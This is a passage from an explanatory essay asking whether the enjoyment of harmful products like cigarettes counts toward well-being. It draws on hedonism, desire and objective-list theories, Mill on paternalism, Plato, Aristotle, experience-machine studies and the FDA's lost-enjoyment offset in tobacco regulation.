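# Pleasure and Harm: Whether a Product with No Health Benefit Can Still Be Good for People

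## What it means to say that a harmful product is good for someone

Cigarettes, alcohol, sugary drinks, gambling and meat are legal in most countries. Many people enjoy them, but each harms either the people who consume it or others (in the case of meat, animals). Philosophers and economists disagree about how to count the enjoyment. Some treat it as a benefit like any other and weigh it against disease and early death. Others doubt that a smoker's pleasure or willingness to pay shows much about whether smoking makes people better off. The dispute matters for governments that tax, restrict or ban these products, because the case for such policies is weaker the more buyers lose from them.

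Suppose a woman smokes one cigarette every evening. She enjoys it, she knows that smoking causes cancer and heart disease, and nobody else breathes the smoke. Her case raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether her enjoyment is a benefit to her at all, whether the cigarette is good for her on balance, with the harm included, and whether anyone else, such as a doctor, her husband or the state, may stop her. The answers are largely independent. Someone could hold that she gains something real each evening but loses more, and that nobody else should stop her. Someone else might think that she comes out ahead, yet favour a ban on selling cigarettes for the sake of the many smokers who do not.

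### Well-being and welfarism

Well-being, which economists more often call welfare, is how good a life is for the person who lives it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Roger Crisp describes it as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to good as a means to something else. By that standard no cigarette is ultimately good for anyone, though one may do a smoker good through the pleasure, calm or company that comes with it. Being good for someone is also different from being morally good. Giving money to charity may be morally good, but it is still an open question whether it is good for the donor.

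In everyday speech "well-being" tends to mean health, but Crisp argues that health, though it may be part of a person's well-being, could not plausibly be all of it. A product with no health benefit may therefore have a benefit of another kind. One can also assess well-being either at a particular time or over a whole life, and these assessments differ for smoking, since a cigarette may make a smoker's evening better but their life as a whole worse.

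Welfarists judge outcomes only by how well off they leave individuals, so health matters to them only insofar as illness and death make lives worse. They count a smoker's enjoyment in the same way, along with a neighbour's discomfort and, if animals have well-being, an animal's suffering. They give no weight to disapproval of smoking as a vice unless the vice makes somebody's life worse. Crisp calls welfarism very tempting but notes that people dispute what it rules out, since those who defend equality or rights can often restate their concern as one for somebody's well-being. Welfarism is hard to reconcile with the belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment even when punishing them benefits no one. Welfarists also still need to explain what well-being consists of.

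### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort the accounts into hedonism, desire theory and objective list theory, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

According to hedonism, only pleasure makes a life better for someone, and only pain makes it worse. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. John Stuart Mill wanted to add its quality, and Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine is the standard objection to counting experiences alone. For a hedonist, the evening cigarette clearly has some value, which could in principle be calculated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman smokes one cigarette each evening for forty years and each gives her ten minutes of pleasure. That comes to about 2,400 hours, while a single year of waking life lasts about 5,800. If the habit shortens her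 life by even one ordinary year, the cigarettes increase her total pleasure only if each minute of smoking adds more than 2.4 times the pleasure of an ordinary waking minute. She might meet that demanding condition, but the pain of any illness would make it harder to meet.

According to a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Crisp traces the theory's present dominance to economics, because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, whereas economists can observe choices, infer preferences from them and use money as a common standard. The simplest version counts the desires a person actually has. If the woman wants a cigarette at seven o'clock and gets one, she is to that extent better off, whether or not she enjoys it. But she also wants to be able to climb the stairs when she is seventy, and a desire theorist who looks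 at her life as a whole must take that desire into account too.

Parfit used an imaginary drug to show a problem with measuring a person's good by adding up their satisfied desires. The drug is free and never runs out. It gives no pleasure but is highly addictive, so anyone who starts taking it wakes every morning with a very strong desire for it and suffers quite severely without it. They would satisfy that desire every day for the rest of their life. By that measure, this is a large gain, yet it is hard to see any reason to start. A desire theorist can reply by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, including the desire not to become an addict. The case matters for tobacco because some smokers may be more like Parfit's addict than like the woman on the balcony.

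Other desire theorists count only the desires that people have, or would have, when they know the facts. Roberto Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes two standards. Ideal preferences are those a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Informed preferences are those a person is able to form from accurate information and considered judgement, and they may still be somewhat incomplete or inconsistent. Smoking could be good for the woman by either standard, because she might know everything about lung cancer and still want her cigarette. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who, knowing all her options, wants above all else to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her, and they should also accept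 that a cigarette can be good for an informed smoker who wants it. Perhaps more often, though, an informed smoker would want the ten minutes of calm but want more strongly to avoid the disease.

Objective list theorists hold that several things, commonly including friendship, knowledge and pleasure, are good for people whether or not they want them. A theorist whose list includes pleasure will say that the cigarette has some value for the woman, and if she shares the balcony with an old friend, friendship may count as well. Health, or the activities it makes possible, may also be on the list, so that illness counts as a loss even in hours when it does not hurt. Critics usually object that such lists are elitist, since they imply that a thing can be good for someone who neither enjoys it nor wants it. Some theorists respond with a hybrid view, on which the items on the list benefit only those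 who enjoy or want them.

### Good in one respect and good on balance

On all three theories, the evening cigarette can have value in one respect, because it brings a real benefit, and still be bad on balance, because something else outweighs that benefit. A hedonist would weigh the pleasure against the larger pain or the lost years of pleasure. A desire theorist would say that the cigarette satisfies one desire but puts stronger ones at risk. A list theorist would say that it provides one good, pleasure, but damages several others.

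Some versions of each theory deny even the limited benefit. If a list of goods omits pleasure, or includes it only where it perfects human nature (as some followers of Aristotle might), the cigarette may have no benefit at all. An informed desire theorist would also deny the benefit if the woman's desire for the cigarette vanished completely once she understood the risks. These positions are coherent, but their defenders have to explain away something most people find obvious. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls such claims platitudes. Gil Hersch quotes his example in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*: "enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it". People can accept both claims without a philosophical theory, and both apply to a smoker.

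The platitudes hold only when other things are equal, so they do not settle whether a product is good for someone on balance. That depends on how much the person enjoys it, how likely it is to make them ill, and how bad the illness would be. It also depends on what they would otherwise have done. If the woman would have enjoyed a cup of tea on the balcony nearly as much, the cigarette adds little to her evening and still carries all of its risk. If the cigarette is the one thing that gets her out of the flat, it adds a good deal more. People often skip these questions and conclude that a product does nothing for someone because it does nothing for her health, or that it is good for her because she enjoys it.

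### Why consumers' preferences might count

Officials and economists can see that the woman keeps buying cigarettes, but they can't directly measure her pleasure. They might pay attention to her purchases for three quite different reasons, each of which gives the purchases a different weight.

The most direct reason to say that a harmful product is good for someone is that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. Hausman (2012) quotes two economists, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that one policy is better for a person than another if and only if the person would choose it. On this view, if a woman buys a cigarette rather than keeping her money, buying it is better for her. The main objection is that people prefer things for reasons that have little to do with their own good. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out that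 preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even a self-interested person to prefer what is worse for them. A man who accepts a drink to avoid offending his host has done what he preferred, but the drink may not have done him good.

Requiring preferences to be informed removes many of these cases, though Hausman thinks that even informed and rational preferences do not make up well-being. Critics add that we can't say how much information is enough without first deciding what is good for people, and that the wishes of a hypothetical, perfectly informed self may reveal little about the actual person. Fumagalli defends the informed version partly by arguing that people who satisfy well-informed and consistent preferences tend to do better than people who satisfy ignorant or inconsistent ones. That seems true, but it supports treating such preferences as a sign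 of welfare at least as well as it supports treating their satisfaction as welfare itself, since it assumes that we can tell separately who is doing better.

Hausman and McPherson recommend treating people's preferences as a sign of what is good for them. Preferences are reliable signs of this, whatever well-being turns out to be, when people are looking after their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Mill had already written in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that the thing chosen is "desirable, or at the least endurable, to him". For Hersch, a choice is evidence of this kind only if the chooser has true beliefs about the options, is competent to evaluate what promotes their own well-being, and is aiming at it. Hersch gives the example of a smoker who knows that she could quit and correctly judges that smoking is bad for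 her, but carries on out of weakness of will. She meets the first two conditions, but her choice does not aim at her own good, so it is no evidence that smoking benefits her.

The evidential view thus treats some purchases as better evidence than others, which makes it attractive for assessing addictive goods. But Sarch (2015) argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that this defence of welfare economics is not yet a full solution. Hersch objects that the platitudes that justify using choices as evidence of well-being also justify using other measures, such as life satisfaction surveys or life expectancy. The evidential view gives no reason to prefer choices when these measures conflict, as they do for tobacco, where sales figures suggest a benefit and mortality figures suggest a loss.

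The economist Robert Sugden would set the question of welfare aside. He argues that people have reason to value the opportunity to choose, whatever their choices do for them. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he gives the example of a thirty-year-old choosing a pension. She can see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without deciding whether the money will eventually go on a world cruise, care in old age or a home for stray dogs. For Sugden, opportunity is prior to welfare in the sense that it gives people the options from which they pursue whatever matters to them. He does not deny that health is an ingredient of well-being, or that there can be good advice about it, but he treats giving that advice as a separate task from deciding which options people should have. He addresses the smoker herself, as a citizen who will want options kept open, and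 does not claim, as an outside moral judge might, that her choice deserves respect.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and one of the commentators to whom Sugden was replying, answers that welfare, meaning the kinds of lives people are able to have, matters most. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, lists more specific problems. Extra options can leave people worse off, through the strain of deciding or through addiction. An option that satisfies none of a person's preferences seems to add nothing to their life. And people often try to reduce their own options, as when a drinker keeps no alcohol in the house, which is odd if more opportunity is always better. Sugden has treated such cases as exceptional, but in the same response to critics he concedes that he says relatively little in his book about self-control beyond "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how often people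 acknowledge such problems in themselves. The concession weakens his argument only slightly for clothes or furniture, but more for cigarettes and gambling, where the people who would like fewer opportunities may be among the heaviest buyers.

### Consumer surplus

Economists measure a buyer's gain by consumer surplus, which is the most the buyer would have paid minus what they did pay. If the woman would pay up to $9 for a pack of cigarettes and the shop charges $6, her surplus is $3. It falls to $1 if a tax raises the price to $8, and to zero if the government bans cigarettes and she obeys. Adding up these losses gives an estimate for all buyers, and regulators have used such estimates to put a monetary value on the enjoyment that a health measure takes away.

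The $3 measures willingness to pay, not pleasure. If a seller began to charge for Parfit's drug, an addict might pay a great deal for it every morning and get no enjoyment from it, because he would be buying relief from suffering that the drug had caused. A person who buys a bottle of wine as a gift may never taste it. To get from the $3 to a gain in well-being, an economist has to infer what people prefer from what they will pay, and then infer what is good for them from what they prefer. The objections above all apply to the second inference.

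Income also affects consumer surplus. Suppose two men enjoy smoking equally, but one would pay $9 for a pack and the other only $7 because he is poorer. At a price of $6, their surpluses are $3 and $1. At $8, the poorer man buys nothing and has no surplus, although he would enjoy a pack as much as before. Unless economists adjust for income, total consumer surplus therefore gives more weight to the pleasures of richer people. Mill made a related point in *On Liberty* when he wrote that "Every increase of cost is a prohibition" to those who cannot afford the higher price.

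An analyst can also easily count the harm twice, or not at all. A buyer who knows the risks and gives them due weight will offer only what the pack is worth to her after allowing for them. Her $9 is then already net of her expected illness, so an analyst who subtracts the illness from it counts it twice. A buyer who ignores the risks will pay as if they did not exist, so her surplus overstates her gain. Neither figure includes harm to other people, except so far as the buyer cares about it.

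### Harm to others and paternalism

None of this shows what other people may do about the cigarette. The classic answer is Mill's harm principle, from the first chapter of *On Liberty*. Mill argued that society may use force, penalties or the moral coercion of public opinion against a person only to keep that person from harming others. A benefit to the person's own body or character is "not a sufficient warrant". Friends and neighbours may reason and plead with the smoker, but they may not compel her. Mill excluded children from the principle, along with whole societies that he considered backward. He based it on utility, which he took to be the final test of all ethical questions, rather than on an abstract right to liberty. He thought that people gain more by letting each other live as they see fit than by forcing each to live as the rest see fit.

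Mill's own applications of the principle in the last chapter of *On Liberty* are more complicated than its short statement suggests. He would let the state require a warning label on poison, since any buyer would want to know that it is poisonous. He thought the law should leave ordinary drunkenness alone, but he would restrict and punish drinking by a person already convicted of violence while drunk. He opposed taxing drink solely to make it harder to get, which he considered a milder form of prohibition, but he approved of taxing it for revenue, because the state must tax something and should choose what consumers can best spare. He declined to take a position on gambling houses. He did think that sellers' interest in encouraging excess was "a real evil", and that it justified some restrictions on the alcohol trade that would otherwise violate liberty.

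Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good, and the harm principle forbids it when the person is a competent adult. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. A husband who throws away his wife's cigarettes to save her lungs is acting paternalistically, but a landlord who forbids smoking because of the smell in the stairwell is not. Legislation is harder to classify because a parliament may have several reasons for one law, and Dworkin asks whether the word "only" is too strict.

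People who accept some paternalism differ over how much. Dworkin draws on the existing debate for several distinctions, two of which apply to the smoker. A soft paternalist would interfere only to make sure that she is acting voluntarily and knows what she is doing, as one might stop a stranger from crossing a bridge he does not know is damaged. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop her even if she meets both conditions. A weak paternalist may interfere only if she cares more about a long life than about her cigarette, because she has then chosen a bad means to her own end. A strong paternalist is also willing to overrule her ends as mistaken, and so may interfere even if she cares more about the cigarette. Dworkin classes a ban on making cigarettes as impure paternalism. The ban restrains the manufacturer, who may not smoke, in order to protect consumers, so it can look like an ordinary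 case of preventing harm to others. It differs from a limit on a factory's smoke because consumers who have the relevant information consent to the harm from cigarettes.

A theory of well-being does not settle which of these positions is right. Crisp points out that one could hold a highly elitist view of what makes a life good, on which the evening cigarette is worth nothing, and also hold that nobody may ever interfere with a person for her own good. But the theory can affect how we weigh the benefits and harms of interfering. If running one's own life is part of what makes it go well, then a woman whose husband or government takes away her cigarettes loses more than the pleasure of smoking, and better lungs may or may not make up for the loss.

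## Plato's itch and Nozick's experience machine: does pleasure count whatever its source?

Critics since Plato have challenged Hausman's platitude that enjoyment contributes to well-being. Most of their arguments are against the claim that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well, so a person can accept them and still count a smoker's enjoyment as a benefit. A few, if they worked, would show that some pleasures add nothing to the lives of the people who have them. Only these would justify ignoring enjoyment when weighing up cigarettes or beer.

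### An itch and a mollusc

In Plato's *Gorgias*, an Athenian named Callicles tells Socrates that the best life is to let one's desires grow as large as possible and be able to satisfy them. He agrees that this includes eating when hungry and drinking when thirsty. Socrates then asks about a man who has an itch and can scratch it as much as he likes, all his life. Callicles thinks the question absurd, but answers that the man would live pleasantly and therefore happily.

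Plato's Socrates uses the example to attack a very strong premise, which he spells out: people who enjoy themselves, "with whatever kind of enjoyment, are happy". Someone could reject that and still think that scratching does the man some good. But Callicles, to avoid contradicting himself, goes further and says that the pleasant and the good are the same. Socrates offers two arguments against him.

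One argument that enjoyment is not the same as doing well uses the example of thirst. Nobody can do well and do badly at the same time, but a thirsty man who drinks feels the pain of thirst and the pleasure of drinking together, and both stop once he has had enough. A hedonist can easily answer that the drinker has something good and something bad at once, and that how well he is doing overall depends on which is greater.

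The other argument compares brave men with cowards. When the enemy retreats, a coward is at least as pleased as a brave man. If pleasure were the good, and people were good because good things were present in them, the coward would be as good a man as the brave one. Here Callicles gives in and says that of course some pleasures are better than others. He could have held out, because the argument assumes that what is good for someone also makes him a good person, and the coward's relief may be good for him without making him admirable.

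Socrates then suggests that the good pleasures of eating and drinking are those that produce health or strength, and the bad ones are those that do the opposite. This is close to the modern view that a product with no health benefit has no benefit. But his arguments don't support that view. At most they show that some pleasures are better than others, and a pleasure that leads to health may be better simply because health is a further good.

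People find Plato's itch example persuasive mainly because a lifetime of scratching sounds wretched. But a hedonist can accept the reasons it would be wretched: itches are unpleasant, scratching is monotonous, and the man has no time for anything he might enjoy more.

Plato gives a cleaner test in the *Philebus*. A young man named Protarchus says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Socrates asks him to imagine that life without mind, memory, knowledge or true opinion. Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself, remember having done so a moment earlier, or be able to work out that he would enjoy himself later. Socrates compares this to the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus no longer wants it.

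Socrates now attacks the premise that pleasure is sufficient. He and Protarchus have already agreed that the good must be complete, so whoever has it needs nothing else. If adding memory and thought makes a life of pleasure more worth choosing, then pleasure alone is not the good. But nobody would choose a life of pure intelligence without some pleasure either, so the best life is a mixture. Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates ranks the ingredients of this life and gives a modest place to "pure" pleasures, which do not depend on a preceding pain. These include the pleasures of colours, sounds and most smells. So although the *Philebus* argues against hedonism, it includes in a good life some enjoyments that do nothing for anyone's health.

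### Bentham's measures and Haydn's life

Bentham would have asked how much pleasure the scratcher gets. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he listed what affects the size of a pleasure or pain: its intensity, its duration, its certainty, its nearness, whether more of the same is likely to follow ("fecundity"), whether the opposite is likely to follow ("purity"), and how many people it reaches. The economist Francis Edgeworth later combined the core factors, intensity and duration, mathematically. *Preferences as fairness judgments* reports that he defined happiness as the integral of the degree of enjoyment over time. If p(t) is how pleasant an experience is at time t, with pain counted as negative, the total is ∫ p(t) dt. When intensity is constant, this is intensity multiplied by duration.

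Suppose that each scratch gives the man one minute of pleasure at intensity 3, followed by two minutes of itching at intensity −1. Each three-minute cycle is worth 3 − 2 = 1 unit, so a waking day of sixteen hours is worth 320. A neighbour whose ordinary day averages 0.5 units a minute gets 480. Bentham can therefore agree that the scratcher has the worse life, without calling scratching an inferior sort of pleasure. But if the pleasure of each scratch had an intensity of 4, the day would be worth 640 units, and Bentham would have to say that the scratcher was better off than his neighbour. He was willing to accept such results. He thought that even the pleasure a malicious man takes in his enemy's pain is good when considered apart from that pain.

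In *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, Crisp (1997) presents a case that makes this willingness look hard to defend. BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces its opening. A soul in heaven must choose between living on earth as the composer Joseph Haydn or as an oyster. Haydn will be successful, cheerful and popular, while the oyster will have only mild sensual pleasure, like that of a person "floating very drunk in a warm bath". Haydn will die at 77, but the oyster can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's pleasure is on average a hundred times as intense as the oyster's, the oyster will have had more pleasure in total after 7,700 years, but few people would choose its life even then.

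The case counts against the assumption that a faint pleasure, if it lasts long enough, must eventually outweigh any other. It gives no reason to think the oyster's pleasure is worthless. The example depends on the oyster gaining a little every year, since otherwise nobody would need to explain why the gains never add up to the value of Haydn's life.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill answered critics who thought hedonism a doctrine fit only for pigs by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If nearly all of them prefer one, even when it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure. The pleasures of Haydn's life would then outrank the oyster's, however long the oyster lived.

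Critics have long answered that this abandons hedonism. If the higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, Mill has gone back to quantity. If they are better for some other reason, such as being nobler, then something besides pleasure makes a life better. Hauskeller finds at least the first step of Mill's reply consistent, because a hedonist can recognise several kinds of pleasure, and the pleasure of reading a book may feel different from any a pig can have. The ranking is harder to justify. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, compares pleasures to wine, where quality and quantity are separate and a person can sensibly trade one for the other. On his reading, Mill never held that a higher pleasure outweighs any amount of a lower one. Saunders thinks this helps Mill with the oyster too. But if quality can be traded for quantity, a long enough oyster life would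 still be better unless each extra century counted for less than the one before.

Crisp devised the oyster example but later defended hedonism. In *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006), he argues that all enjoyable experiences share a feeling tone, and he answers both the "swine" objection and Nozick's. If he is right about the feeling tone, then scratching, smoking and listening to a string quartet can all have the same good-making quality in different amounts. Mill would probably have called the taste of the evening cigarette a lower pleasure, but lower pleasures also count on his view.

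### Feldman's attitudinal hedonism

Other hedonists deny that pleasures share any feeling. Feldman (1997) writes in *Utilitarianism, Hedonism, and Desert* that "there simply is no such feeling" as pleasure itself. People find pleasure in very different sensations, and Feldman argues that an attitude unites these sensations. Someone has attitudinal pleasure when they are pleased about something, as a parent may be pleased that a child has passed an exam. A sensation is pleasant when the person having it is pleased to have it. The woman on the balcony may be pleased by the taste of her cigarette, by the quiet, or by having got through the day, and each would count as pleasure even if she had no distinct feeling of pleasure.

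The simplest version of Feldman's theory measures the value of each pleasure by its intensity and duration, as Bentham did, so it ranks the scratcher's life as high as Bentham would. But an attitude has an object, so the value of a pleasure can also depend on what it is about. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Feldman described a truth-adjusted version, on which being pleased about something is worth more if it is really the case, and a desert-adjusted version, on which it is worth more if its object deserves to be enjoyed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family and colleagues love and respect him, while all of them are deceiving him for their own gain. On the truth-adjusted view, his pleasure is worth less than the same pleasure would be if they really did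 love and respect him.

Feldman's view faces the objection that critics raised against Mill. If two equally intense pleasures differ in value because one is about something true, then truth seems to contribute some of the value. Feldman can reply that truth has no value apart from pleasure and only affects how much the pleasure is worth. Whether or not this still counts as hedonism, it gives little reason to discount the pleasure people get from ordinary products. A drinker who enjoys the taste of her wine is not mistaken about how it tastes. The desert adjustment might lower the value of her pleasure, but someone would first have to explain why the taste of wine does not deserve to be enjoyed.

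### Aristotle: a pleasure is as good as its activity

Aristotle thought that pleasures had to be judged together with the activities they accompany. In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that a pleasure completes an activity, as bloom completes youth. Each activity has its own pleasure, which helps people to do it better and for longer. People who enjoy geometry become better at it, but music lovers cannot follow an argument if they overhear a flute. He therefore holds that pleasures differ as activities do, and that each is good, bad or neither according to the activity it belongs to.

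This is a far more serious challenge to the evening cigarette than the itch or the oyster. Bentham asks how much the woman enjoys it, but Aristotle would want to know what she is doing. If she is only drawing smoke into her lungs, it is hard to see what would make the activity good, and her pleasure would be neutral or worse. If she is resting after work or talking to a friend, her pleasure could be good, because Aristotle thought that friendship was indispensable to a good life and that people need relaxation because they cannot work without a break. But he also noticed that people in the theatre eat sweets mostly when the actors are bad, so he might have asked whether the cigarette was part of the conversation or a distraction from it.

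He was less severe about eating and drinking than this might suggest. Everyone enjoys good food and wine in some way, he says, but not everyone does so as they should, and the fault lies in excess. His temperate person moderately desires pleasant things that are good for health, and also other pleasant things, as long as they do not get in the way of health, are not shameful and are not too expensive. So a glass of wine at dinner needs no health benefit to belong in a good life. Heavy drinking and most people's smoking fail this test because they damage health, not because the pleasure is useless.

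It is hard to decide which activities are good. Aristotle relies on the judgement of a good person, who sees things as they really are, and he compares people with corrupt tastes to invalids who find sweet things bitter. A modern reader may suspect that such a judge would share the tastes of educated Athenians. If one judges activities narrowly, as puffing, sipping or chewing, hardly any harmless pleasure belongs to an activity with some point. One can avoid the problem of choosing a judge by treating activities more broadly, as rest, conversation or play, but then almost any harmless pleasure qualifies.

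### The experience machine as an argument

Nozick's experience machine is the best-known modern objection to hedonism. He first described it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and returned to it in *The Examined Life* (1989), from which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the fuller version. The machine can give someone any experience they want, such as writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, or loving someone and being loved in return. Once connected, they will not remember having chosen it. The machine works perfectly, and since everyone else has the same offer, nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asks whether the reader would connect for life, and he expected most people to refuse.

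The encyclopedia argues that the case works best as an inference to the best explanation, which one can set out like this:

1. If hedonism is true, the life with the best balance of pleasure over pain is the best life for the person who lives it.
2. A life in the machine would have a better balance than the life most people would otherwise lead.
3. Most people would nevertheless refuse to connect.
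4. The best explanation for their refusal is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
5. The best explanation for its mattering to so many people is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
6. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people, and hedonism is false.

Nozick concludes that experience is not the only thing that matters, so the machine's pleasures may still be worth something. He chose wonderful experiences because they give people a reason to connect. If the machine were boring, we would learn little about the value of reality from people's refusal to enter it.

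Smoking and drinking are also very different from using the machine. A smoker's tobacco, balcony and friend are all real, so even someone who thought that illusory pleasures had no value could not object to hers on that ground. Alcohol is a slightly closer parallel, since it can make a dull party seem amusing. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested something similar by offering people a pill instead of the machine, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. According to the encyclopedia, the pill raises a different question, because it changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. The risk with the pill is having feelings that do not suit the situation, which people evidently mind less than living in a tank.

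### Testing the refusal

Nozick did not test his prediction. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, gave the original story to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople made mistakes in imagining the story, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

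Felipe De Brigard had earlier reversed the question by asking American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave it. He varied what he told each group of 24 students about their real lives. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of those told nothing wanted to return to reality, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

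If contact with reality were overwhelmingly important to people, more than three of the 24 students should have chosen the prison. If only pleasure mattered to them, nearly everyone should have chosen Monaco. De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates this bias with an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and then allowed to swap. Only about 10% did, although roughly half should have wanted to because the gifts were assigned without regard to taste. Nozick and De Brigard both ask people whether they would give up the life they have, but that life is real only in Nozick's scenario.

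The groups were small, and the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) also points out that De Brigard reversed the bias by making the machine the status quo, but didn't remove it. De Brigard's results show that familiarity affects the answers, but they don't show what people would choose if it had no effect.

Weijers tried to remove it. He asked students what a stranger named Boris should do for his own good. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and has had most of his best experiences in the machine. Of 77 students, about 55% recommended the machine, compared with the 16% who would have accepted Nozick's offer. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) attributes 16 points of that roughly 40-point rise to clearing irrelevant details out of the story,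 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting Boris's past evenly. Weijers concluded that the cleaned-up story gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) conclude from this that the explanation in premise 4 of Nozick's argument is wrong, and that even premise 3 is false once the scenario is cleaned up.

Rowland thinks that this goes too far. Boris's life in the machine is much more enjoyable than his real one, so even someone who isn't a hedonist may recommend it because they think that a large amount of pleasure outweighs contact with reality. To rule out this explanation, Rowland made Boris equally happy either way and asked 81 people recruited online which life they would recommend. This time 73 of them, or 90%, recommended reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would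 be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland did not let participants answer that it makes no difference, which is the answer a hedonist should give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland anticipates the objection, noting that participants explained their choices and only one of the 73 said they would have picked such an option. There is also a subtler difficulty, which Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem. When the two lives are equally pleasant, a person who chooses reality gives up no pleasure, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it, in case reality matters too. The 90% figure therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

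People who refuse the machine may also care more about keeping other people in their lives than about reality as such. In 2018 Weijers offered 140 Americans a personal machine with no real people in it, and 42% said that accepting would be best for them. He then told a different group of 101 that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% of that group would accept. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) asks whether the earlier preference for the familiar was a bias, since it is not irrational to want to stay near friends. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still attributes the refusals to status quo bias and risk aversion, and he points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find their simulated experiences meaningful.

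These results are all consistent with the claim that pleasure is one good among others. When Rowland held pleasure equal, nearly everyone chose reality. When Weijers made the machine much more pleasant, just over half chose the machine. Most of De Brigard's students preferred a pleasant illusion to a real prison. People who choose the machine or the illusion for its pleasantness are treating pleasure as worth having, even if it means giving up some other things they value.

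### Views on which harmless enjoyment is worth nothing

On a few serious views, harmless enjoyment has no value. The Stoics held that only virtue is good and that pleasure is neither good nor bad, since people can enjoy themselves while living badly. On their view, the evening cigarette does nothing for the woman's well-being. But they also denied that health is good and that illness and death are bad. So a Stoic who dismisses the enjoyment of smoking cannot count lung cancer as a loss either.

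Plato mentions another view in the *Philebus*, that what people call pleasure is only an escape from pain. This fits scratching well, and perhaps an addict's first cigarette of the morning. It fits the taste of chocolate much less well, because a person need not be hungry or unhappy to like it. Even where the view is right, an escape from pain is worth something to a person in pain, unless the product that relieves the pain also caused it, as Parfit's drug does.

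The remaining position is a strict reading of Aristotle, on which the pleasure of a pointless activity is also pointless. Its defenders avoid the Stoic's problem, because they can count health as a good while giving enjoyment no weight. But they have to say that a person who likes lying in a warm bath, wants to, and harms nobody gets nothing from it, except perhaps rest. An official who gives the enjoyment of a product no weight must either accept that consequence or show that its users are not really enjoying it.

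## Tobacco warnings in the United States: putting a price on lost enjoyment

Economists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have had to put a dollar value on smokers' enjoyment or explain why they have not. A 1993 executive order requires federal agencies to set out the costs and benefits of any major regulation, including any with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. When a tobacco rule leads people to smoke less, much of the benefit is better health for the smokers themselves. But those who enjoyed smoking also lose that enjoyment, and the FDA has at times subtracted this loss from the health gain. The share it subtracts is the lost-enjoyment offset. If a rule brings smokers $100 million worth of better health and the offset is 70%, only $30 million counts as a benefit.

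### From no offset to a range of 10% to 93%

*Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Levy, Norton and Smith, 2016) traces how the FDA's treatment of lost enjoyment changed over two decades. The agency first faced the issue in 1995, when it proposed restricting minors' access to cigarettes. It admitted that lost enjoyment was hard to calculate, but counted none because adults would remain free to buy tobacco. It did not argue that teenagers get no pleasure from smoking. The Supreme Court later held that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes, and Congress did not grant it until 2009.

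The 2009 law required graphic warnings on cigarette packs. When the FDA proposed them in November 2010, it also proposed an offset of one half. It named this the "Cutler adjustment factor" after a 2002 study in which David Cutler, Jonathan Gruber and other economists assessed the tobacco industry's legal settlement with the states. According to Levy and colleagues, however, the economists took no position in that study on how to value the lost pleasure.

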